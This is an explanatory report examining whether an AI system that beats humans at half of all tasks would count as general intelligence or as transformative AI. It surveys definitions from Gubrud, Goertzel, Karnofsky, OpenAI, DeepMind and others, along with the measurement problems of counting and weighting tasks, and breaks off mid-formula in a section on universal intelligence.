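# Does an AI system that beats humans at half of all tasks count as general intelligence, and would it be transformative?

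## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at roughly human level, though writers disagree about how broad and how good those abilities must be. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its range of abilities. People often treat the two terms as interchangeable because they have in mind a machine that can do everything a person can, which would be general by any standard and would very probably upend the economy too.

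A system's task coverage is the share of tasks on some list at which it reaches a given level of human performance. An AI system that outperforms humans at half of all tasks, and does worse than humans at the rest, has a task coverage of one half and is called a "half-coverage system" here. Whether it should be called AGI depends on what people wanted that term to refer to. To judge whether it would be transformative, we have to ask how it would affect output, wages, science and war. Someone could call it AGI and expect little to change, or refuse to call it AGI and expect an upheaval.

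### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take the place of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. His examples included organising a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, but they had to be able to replace people, so his definition already combined an ability with an expected effect.

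The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. They had been using "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the term first. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed the wrong name for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" in a sense that concerned whether machines have minds. "General" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed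 to measure.

In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "narrow AI", meaning programs that work in a single specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. They conceded that some of these programs were extremely successful, but thought they lacked the ability to handle varied problems in varied domains and, above all, to learn, including learning to solve new types of problem better with experience. According to Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, which is still updated, many researchers in the field that grew up around the book regarded AGI as simply the original goal of AI. They added the "G" to distinguish themselves from the problem-specific work that, in their view, had taken over the name.

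Nobody in this early history arrived at the idea by counting tasks, and its founders did not expect ability to be spread evenly. Goertzel accepts that no real intelligence will ever be totally general and that every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Human ability is uneven too. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much more accurately when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Unevenness alone therefore does not disqualify a system that beats humans at half of all tasks, but the founders left open how uneven a system can be and still count as general.

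It helps to distinguish breadth from skill, which Musser treats as independent dimensions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text, were general although they could barely put a sentence together. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks has superhuman skill over a wide but incomplete range, a combination that the old contrast between narrow and general AI did not cover.

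### Why the question is live in 2026

The leading AI models of 2026 are jagged, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes models that produce breakthroughs in mathematics and programming but still fail at questions most people find trivial. One test question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get it wrong.

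Some executives nevertheless think that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Researchers whom Musser interviewed that month were split, with one dating AGI to the early language models and another denying that present machines qualify. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". None of these people had measured what share of all tasks a model can do. The half-coverage system simplifies the pattern they were arguing about by setting that share at one half.

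### What "transformative" means

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky wanted to sort possible AI systems by how many people they would affect and how deeply. His short definition covers any AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

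He knew that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. One is met by AI systems that could carry out, without human help, every necessary function of human scientists in developing some other technology that people eventually come to see as the main driver of such a transition. Another is met by technologies with AI at their core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they become advanced enough to be the main driver themselves. The remaining condition is met by systems that can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages", provided they can do so "unaided" and at costs "in the same range as what it would cost to employ humans".

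The conditions on science and on AI-centred technology both refer to the great transition, so nobody can be sure that a system meets them until the transition is well under way. But an observer could in principle check the work condition beforehand, and it contains a number close to one half, so its exact wording matters.

Karnofsky offers two measures, jobs and wages, and the "and/or" means that passing on either is enough. They can give very different results. Suppose an economy has ten full-time workers, six earning 1 unit a day and four earning 6, for a total of 30 units. A machine that can replace the six low-paid workers covers 60% of the jobs and 20% of the wages. A machine that can replace three of the high-paid workers covers 30% of the jobs and 60% of the wages. Both pass if they work unaided and cost about as much as the workers, though they may have no tasks in common. Neither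 measure is a count of tasks, so covering half of all tasks does not translate directly into a score on Karnofsky's test.

The idea of tasks that "account for" jobs and wages is also ambiguous. Suppose a system can do half of the work in every occupation, measured by pay, and none of the other half. If the condition is about whole jobs, this system covers none, since each job still needs a person. If the condition allows adding up tasks across the economy, the same system covers 50% of world wages and is one task short of the threshold. Karnofsky does not choose between these readings, and in 2016 he had little reason to, but the answer for a half-coverage system depends on that choice.

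Karnofsky does not require AI to be cheaper than people, but its cost must be in the same range, which excludes a system that can do most of the world's work at a hundred times the wage. He also requires the AI to work "unaided", which excludes a system that needs a person to check each step. A system described only as beating humans at half of all tasks might fail either requirement. Beating humans is more than Karnofsky requires, though, because his systems need only perform the tasks.

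Two more details make Karnofsky's condition a less reliable sign of visible change. He wrote of systems capable of the work, so a system could qualify before any firm had adopted it. He also fixed the list of tasks at 2016, so work that people have taken up since then does not count. AI could therefore meet the condition while most adults still had jobs, provided those jobs consisted of things that hardly anyone did for a living in 2016.

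Karnofsky acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he expected that AI meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" also meet the short one. He gave two reasons for the work condition: such a system would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, and anything so broad would probably far surpass people in some domains and so would likely satisfy one of the other conditions. These expectations are plausible, but he did not derive them from an economic model, and the step from half of all wages to an industrial revolution is the part of the argument that most needs one.

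### How big a change counts

Many readers took the comparison with the industrial revolution too lightly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other on the charts, including those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions. By this standard, an invention as important as electricity would not count as transformative.

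Muehlhauser noted in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full effect of AI to show up within a few decades. It thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have more or less "locked in" the effect, much as the consequences of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. On this view, ordinary growth figures in a technology's early years do not rule out that it is transformative. But this also makes it very hard to refute a claim that a technology is transformative while the claim still matters, since an observer in 1810 would have had trouble telling whether a promising new engine had already locked in a revolution.

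Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought a single threshold was too crude. Consultants and governments were already using "transformative" for AI's effects on banking or office work, while Karnofsky used it for a break in the history of civilisation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked for what all transformative changes have in common and settled on practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo the change, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. They then defined three levels of transformative change by its breadth (how many parts of life it reaches) and its extremity (how large it is for its time).

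| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison | Possible route for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance technology; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, with a pervasive rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; automated decision-making |
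| Radically transformative | As above, and so extreme that measures of human progress and well-being change radically, or trends that seemed irreversible go into reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do the majority of economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the level that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative". A technology that only had as much impact as electricity would be transformative by their definition but not by his. This report uses "transformative" in Karnofsky's stronger sense from here on.

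Their route to the top level again involves a majority of tasks, but they offer it as one plausible path and set no minimum. One system could do all the tasks, or many separate services could share them. They also point out that history has no clear example of a single technology causing change on this scale, and that even the steam engine's part in the industrial revolution is disputed. Such change seems to have come from clusters of inventions, together with other changes in society. They argue that AI could still cause it, because AI is less a single technology than a method for producing a whole cluster of them.

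### Why breadth is not a requirement

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with AGI, superintelligence and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A system that fitted any of these descriptions would probably be transformative, but he deliberately defined the term so that a transformative system need not fit any of them. It might owe its impact to a fairly small number of domains in which it does better than people. He wanted to include such systems because their benefits and dangers could differ from those of a superintelligence and still be worth an organisation's attention, and because they affected his forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. An important reason for this estimate was that there were many ways to get there, some of which did not involve copying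 everything, or even most things, that a human brain does.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly worried that terms like "human-level AI" could mislead planners by focusing their attention on machines that resemble people. A government that waits for such a machine may miss a surveillance system or autonomous weapon that changes society first. They used nuclear weapons as an example of how a technology with few uses can permanently alter relations between great powers.

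An AI system could be transformative without being general. Karnofsky gave the example of AI that speeds up progress in particular, very important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. Such a system might be able to read the research literature on energy, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them, but be unable to write a letter or plan a journey. It could do only a tiny fraction of all tasks, and nobody would call it general. If its discoveries made energy almost free, it could still cause a change as large as the one that began with coal and steam.

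The opposite case is a system that can do nearly everything but that hardly anyone can afford to use. OpenAI's o3 model showed a milder form of this problem in early 2025. It did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, a test of coloured-grid puzzles, but Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, reported a cost of about $30 per puzzle in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Prices have fallen steeply since then. Still, a machine that matched people at every task but cost $3,000 for each small piece of work would have a better claim to the name AGI than any system that beat them at only half. Most employers would still hire people.

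## What half of all tasks can mean

To check a claim that some AI system beats humans at half of all tasks, we would need a list of the tasks, a rule for how much each one counts, and a decision about which humans the system has to beat. As a formula, task coverage is

coverage = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the system beats the chosen humans at task i and 0 if it does not, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Simply counting tasks means giving each of the n tasks a weight of 1/n. A change in the list, the weights or the humans can change the answer while the system itself stays the same.

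### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks, 60 are computer work and 40 are manual work. An AI system that beats skilled workers at 50 of the computer tasks and none of the manual ones covers 50% of all tasks. Someone who counted only the computer tasks would get 50 out of 60, or 83%.

Suppose a statistician revises the list and splits each task that the system wins into two, so that "write and check the monthly report" becomes "write the monthly report" and "check the monthly report". The list now has 150 entries and the system wins 100 of them, so its coverage is 67%. If the statistician had split the 50 lost tasks instead, coverage would have dropped to 33%, even though the system's abilities would be the same in both cases.

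Tasks can also be weighted by working hours or by wages. If the tasks that the system wins take up 30% of all working hours but earn 50% of all wages, the system reaches half by wages but not by hours. An hour spent on those tasks would pay about 2.3 times as much as an hour spent on the rest.

| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Computer tasks only | 50 of 60 | 83% |
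| All tasks, after splitting the won ones | 100 of 150 | 67% |
| All tasks, after splitting the lost ones | 50 of 150 | 33% |
| Hours worked | Assumed | 30% |
| Wages paid | Assumed | 50% |

The wage figure matches the original count only by coincidence.

### Making the list

Researchers who study paid work usually start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file describes what workers in each occupation do and has 18,838 entries. Each entry belongs to only one occupation, so similar work in different jobs appears many times. Another O*NET file, *DWA Reference*, groups the same work into 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as advising others on health and safety. A system that beats humans at half the entries in one file might not beat them at half the entries in the other.

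In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) looked for a way to decide which AI systems should count as "general purpose" under the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. One option was to count the distinct tasks a system can do. The candidate lists included O*NET's task statements (about 19,500 in an older release), 300 broader activities from the same database, and the 213 tasks in BIG-bench, a test for language models. But they pointed out that O*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks, although they could easily be one.

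Descriptions of a single piece of work can vary even more. Suppose a language model translates messages on a social media platform. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, ask whether its use is social media, translation or merely predicting the next fragment of text. All three descriptions are accurate, but the broadest makes the system look very general and the narrowest makes it look very specialised.

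Researchers who have tried to exclude physical work from O*NET have ended up with very different lists of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had the language model GPT-4o label every task and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) kept 10,131 of 18,796 tasks, or 54%, while *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) kept 2,131, or 11%. The filters served different purposes, so the differences don't mean that any of them is wrong. But if Epoch AI's labels are right, software without a robot body could not cover half of O*NET even if it beat humans at every task it could do. If the 54% figure is right, it would have to beat humans at about 93% of the computer tasks to reach half.

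Tests for AI systems do not supply a complete list either. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare them to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to display everything in the world, with one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall. They examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, which many researchers had treated as measures of general ability. They argue that such tests are "samples of convenience", in which developers put together whatever tasks were easily available, without a theory of the abilities they wanted to measure. It is hard to infer from a score on such a test how well a system would do on other tasks.

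### Counting hours or wages

Even when everyone agrees on a list of tasks, counting every task equally is an odd choice, because a task that fills a worker's day then counts no more than one that comes up once a year. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates how US labour divides among 8,491 tasks. The largest 1% of tasks take up 18% of the labour, and the largest 10% take up 61%. A system that beat humans at only that largest 10% would therefore cover more labour than one that beat them at all the other tasks, which take up 39%.

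Accounting for how long tasks take can also change how much of a single job AI seems to affect. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated durations for nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks, because O*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes each time. They had a language model judge which task takes longer in every pair within an occupation, and used the answers to rank the tasks. Then they solved for durations that fitted both the ranking and a seven-hour working day. They used these estimates to recalculate how much of each job is "exposed" to AI. A task is exposed, roughly, if language models could save much of the time it takes.

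| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | About 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A massage therapist's exposed tasks include writing treatment plans and keeping records, which take up little of the day. (In the 44% figure, less central tasks get half weight.) Actuaries spend most of their time on the exposed tasks of analysing statistics and calculating premiums, and little of it negotiating contracts or testifying before public agencies, which aren't exposed.

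The time estimates are rough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their rankings with those of workers in only five occupations, with 10 or 11 workers in each. Agreement was moderate, about the same as between a typical worker and the group. In 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution. Still, only a very large error would close a gap like the one between 37% and 89%. These figures measure exposure, which is a weaker condition than beating a human, rather than task coverage, but the choice of weights would affect coverage in the same way.

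Weighting tasks by wages can raise a set of them above half of the total. Bouquet and Sheffi looked at tasks that people could do in half the time or less with language models built into other software. These tasks account for 42% of US labour but 51% of the wage bill. The calculation assumes that all tasks within a job take equally long each time they are done, and it divides each worker's pay among tasks in proportion to labour. The wage figure therefore reflects which occupations contain the tasks, and is little guide to what an employer would pay for any one of them separately. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) similarly adds up the wage value of the work that AI systems can technically perform.

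The pandemic prompted a similar calculation for whole jobs. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Epoch AI's 34% is a share of tasks, not of jobs. Epoch AI found that all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. It suggests that different standards may explain part of the gap between 13% and 37%, since during the pandemic people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

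Measuring by hours or wages has a clear advantage over a simple count, because coverage stays the same when a statistician splits a task. The two parts together take as long and earn as much as the original. Wages matter for Karnofsky's test of transformative AI, and hours for how much working time a system could free up. But neither measures breadth well, and "general" refers to breadth. The system that beats humans at only the largest tenth of tasks would cover most labour and still be fairly narrow. Both measures also ignore unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

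### Why "every possible task" has no natural weighting

It might seem that we could avoid these choices by dropping occupational lists and considering every task that could exist. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this only hides them. Majumdar defines a task as an environment together with a way of scoring what happens in it. A system's generality is its average score on tasks drawn at random:

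G(A) = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, Π is its score on a task, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tools. The probability distribution μ determines how likely each task is to come up, so it plays the same role as the weights in the coverage formula. If Π is 1 when the system beats a human and 0 otherwise, G is task coverage. Majumdar's full definition of AGI also requires a system to adapt, to transfer what it has learned and to withstand small disturbances, among other things, but each requirement also depends on how likely each task is.

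Majumdar proves that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another, by putting all the weight first on a task the system does well and then on one it does badly. Nobody would seriously propose either distribution, but less extreme ones can also change the result for a system that beats humans at half of all tasks. Its coverage is 90% if the tasks it wins have 90% of the weight, and 10% if they have 10%.

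One response is to require good results under every possible distribution of tasks. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all distributions is its score on its worst task, so the requirement means having no weak tasks. Neither a half-coverage system nor any human meets it.

Majumdar goes further and claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof supports a weaker claim. It moves weight to a task that the system fails, and the amount moved must exceed the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If a definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and a system currently fails on none, moving 1% of the weight doesn't change whether the system counts as general. Small changes matter only for a system already close to the threshold, as a half-coverage system would be if the threshold were one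 half.

If there are infinitely many tasks, we can't give them all the same weight. Any equal positive weight, however small, makes the total infinite, and a weight of zero makes the total zero. We could instead go down an endless list of tasks and track the share the system has won so far, but the result depends on how the list is ordered. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we list two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …), every number still appears, but the share of even numbers settles at one third. Counting written descriptions of tasks runs into the earlier problem of splitting because, as Majumdar notes, several descriptions can refer to the same task.

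When the set of possible tasks is finite, we can weight them all equally, but this can make the comparison pointless. Majumdar cites the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible rule linking inputs to outputs. For example, if the task is to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, then for every possible string that continues with a zero, there is another that starts identically and continues with a one. Across all these strings, a mathematician, a language model and a coin toss would each be right half the time. People do better than a coin toss in real life because the world has regularities, and any list of tasks we care about already reflects them.

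Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that specify no distribution of tasks are undefined rather than false. This is correct within the framework, but an economist can still ask a meaningful question by specifying a distribution, such as US paid work in a given year, weighted by hours. The answer applies only to that list of tasks and those weights.

### Half of the tasks, half of the attempts, half of the marks

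A figure of 50% can also refer to different kinds of success. Suppose one system always beats skilled workers at 50 out of 100 tasks and always loses at the other 50, while a second system wins half of its attempts at every task. Both win half of their attempts overall. An employer could give the first system the 50 tasks it wins and keep people on the rest, but would have to check all of the second system's work. The second system beats humans at 100% of tasks if winning half of the time is enough for a task to count, and at 0% if it has to win more often than that.

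Scoring half the marks on a test is different from beating humans at half of all tasks, because marks don't compare the model with people. *Superhuman?*, Mollick's 2024 essay on One Useful Thing, gives human scores for MMLU, a test with hard questions on many subjects. People without special training score about 35%, and experts score about 90% in their own fields. A model that scored 50% in every subject would beat untrained people in all of them but would not beat experts in their own fields.

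These meanings are easy to mix up, even in careful work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compare what AI models and experienced professionals produce for the same assignment. On 220 tasks, the graders rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as at least as good as the professional's. The paper's next sentence gives the result as "just over half the tasks". Both figures could be true, because each task involved nine comparisons per model, and a model can win narrowly at most tasks while losing badly at the others. But both figures include ties, so neither is the share of tasks at which the model outperformed people.

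### Which humans the system has to beat

Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, because people differ so much in education, experience and access to tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort are allowed. The choice of humans alone can decide whether a system is above or below the median. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. A later analysis, which Mollick summarises in One Useful Thing, put it in the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

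The share of tasks an AI system can do also depends on the quality required. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. They judged 60% of the results at least minimally sufficient without editing, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. These are shares of attempts, pooled across strong and weak models, so they don't measure the share of tasks any single system can do. The 49.7% also doesn't show that AI beats humans at half of all tasks, because it includes work that only matched an average worker's.

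The median adult would be bad at most specialised work. Few adults can draft a patent application or fly an airliner, so a system could beat the median adult at thousands of O*NET tasks and still do them too badly to be useful. It would be hard to beat the same adult at everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces or calming a crying child.

A skilled worker, meaning someone who does the task for a living, is a better comparator if we want to know whether employers would use the system instead. This is a different person for each task, and how skilled they should be is still debatable. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of professional experience, and their experts averaged 14 years, which is a higher bar than the average worker in the study by Mertens and colleagues.

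The best expert in the world matters most where a single result can be copied everywhere, as in mathematics or drug discovery. Mollick's essay also uses comparisons with human experts to distinguish levels of ability. A machine that beats the average expert at one important and intellectually difficult task has "Artificial Focused Intelligence", even if the best people are still ahead of it. "Weak AGI" beats the average expert at all the tasks in their job, but only for some jobs. AGI can do any task better than a human. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks could be weak AGI if those tasks made up whole jobs, but not if every job included some tasks it could not do.

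Beating all of humanity is harder still, but the phrase is ambiguous. "All of humanity" can mean the best person at each task, and no individual would meet that standard at more than a few tasks. It can also mean people working together, who can do things no one can do alone, such as designing an airliner or running a health service.

Finally, the comparison depends on which tools each side may use. In the tests by Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, so it would hardly be fair to deny an accountant a spreadsheet. The difficult case is a person who may use the AI system being tested. This person could always hand in the system's work unchanged, so the system could win only where people make its work worse. Mollick mentions signs that this happens in the diagnosis of complex diseases, but at most tasks a sensible person with the system should do at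 least as well as the system alone. So as more workers use AI, a system's coverage measured against them could fall even if its abilities stayed the same.

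## Whether definitions of general intelligence admit such a system

Most published definitions of AGI exclude a system that beats humans at exactly half of all tasks. Some require nearly every task, so the system falls far short, while others require "most" tasks, so it falls short by just one. Definitions based on learning can't be applied using the share of tasks alone. A few researchers use a more lenient standard, which such a system would probably meet.

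### Nearly all tasks

Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists this among the four most prominent definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

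A system that loses to people at half of all cognitive tasks fails both definitions. But both definitions exclude physical work, while "half of all tasks" includes it, so systems that beat humans at half of all tasks can cover very different shares of cognitive work. In the hypothetical economy with 60 computer tasks and 40 manual ones, a system that wins 50 of the computer tasks and no manual ones covers 83% of the cognitive work, which is still hard to call "nearly all". A robot that wins all 40 manual tasks and 10 computer tasks covers only 17%. If only 52 of the 100 tasks were cognitive and a system won 50 of them, it would cover 96% of the cognitive work and have a good claim to being general intelligence.

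### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". If "most" means more than half, a system that outperforms people at exactly half of this work falls just short, while 51% would be enough. Because the charter refers to economic value, it is better to weight tasks by wages than to count them equally, and a system that beats humans at half of all tasks could cover well over or well under half when they are weighted this way. The system must also be highly autonomous, which excludes one that outperforms people only when a person supervises it.

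Others read the charter more strictly. Todd takes it to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) match it to a level at which AI does as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks falls far short of both standards, though the charter's wording doesn't seem to require either.

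Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence, since some parts of it, such as emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. They add that legal or ethical concerns might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not intend its definition to cover physical work. If so, whether the system qualifies again depends on how many of the tasks where it doesn't beat humans are physical.

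### The 50th percentile in DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues also use a 50% threshold, but it refers to a share of people rather than a share of tasks. They rate how well a system does each task separately from how many tasks it can do that well. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, those are adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The lowest level, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

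A general system earns a level by meeting its standard on "most cognitive tasks". It also needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Suppose someone tests a system that has those abilities on 100 cognitive tasks, and takes "most" to mean more than half:

| Tasks done at least as well as the middle skilled adult | The remaining tasks | Highest general level |
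|---|---|---|
| 50 | As well as an unskilled person | Emerging AGI |
| 50, all better than any human | As well as an unskilled person | Emerging AGI |
| 50 | Worse than an unskilled person | None |
| 51 | Worse than an unskilled person | Competent AGI |

Under Morris and colleagues' definitions, superhuman skill at half of the tasks doesn't raise a system's rating, because skill can't make up for missing breadth. If there are 100 tasks, however, going from 50 to 51 takes a system from no general level to Competent AGI, even if it is useless at the other 49. They probably did not intend this result, but they don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", and any fixed threshold produces a jump somewhere. They rated the language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because the models were competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but not at most.

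This count would be hard to carry out on a real system. Aguilera Briones notes that Morris and colleagues describe what a future set of tests should look like but don't supply one, and that they give no procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests.

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, has since helped to write a looser definition. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but they compare the system with today's people in general rather than with skilled adults, which is a much lower bar for specialised work such as drafting patents. Even so, they judge current models "not yet general enough", though already superhuman in many respects. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so they do not object to uneven abilities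 as such.

### Counting domains

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality by domains of work, on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system can do a single thing, such as play one game, and a level 2 system has mastered a family of related tasks. Level 3 covers several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. A level 4 system must operate successfully in a majority of human cognitive domains, and a level 5, or "fully general", system must be able to do every cognitive task in every domain.

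A half-coverage system's level depends on how its wins are distributed. If it wins every task in half of the domains and none in the others, it is at level 3, one domain short of level 4. If it wins half of the tasks in every domain, it could be at level 4, provided that this counts as operating successfully. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't define success precisely, but they put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3, so they can't have required a system to beat skilled workers. By that lenient standard, an evenly spread half-coverage system would probably reach level 4. It could reach level 5 only if all the tasks it lost were physical.

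### Definitions that rest on a test or a property

Morris and colleagues also review several definitions that don't set a share of tasks:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on a half-coverage system |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test (Alan Turing, 1950) | Passing for a human in a text conversation | Passes if conversation is among its strengths |
| Strong AI (John Searle, 1980) | Having a mind that really understands | Undecided, since the definition concerns how the system works |
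| Gary Marcus (2022) | Human-like flexibility and reliability, with five trial tasks that include cooking in any kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Probably fails, since some of the five are likely to be in the lost half |
| Artificial capable intelligence (Mustafa Suleyman, 2023) | Turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months | Passes if its strengths include running a business |
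| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) | A wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input | Passes if its wins are varied, as its authors thought the models of 2023 already did |

A system can pass Turing's or Suleyman's test while performing badly at most other tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require breadth, but Morris and colleagues object that they set no standard of performance. Mathematics would count toward a model's breadth even if the model often got it wrong.

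*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides human ability into ten cognitive domains, based on a psychological theory of intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57% on this scale, where 100% is the human level, but the score measures abilities such as memory and visual processing, not the share of tasks a system can do. Under this definition, a system that beats humans at half of all tasks would not count as AGI if it had a serious weakness in any of the ten domains.

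Such a weakness might not be obvious from the system's work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model that looks up documents can appear to have a good long-term memory, though it has learned nothing from experience. It might beat humans at many tasks this way and still be unable to improve at a job over time.

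### Universal intelligence

Some definitions put learning at the centre. The best-known mathematical one comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An environment is any world that a computer program could simulate, together with a rule that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. Because the weights shrink so quickly, the sum over infinitely many environments stays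 finite.

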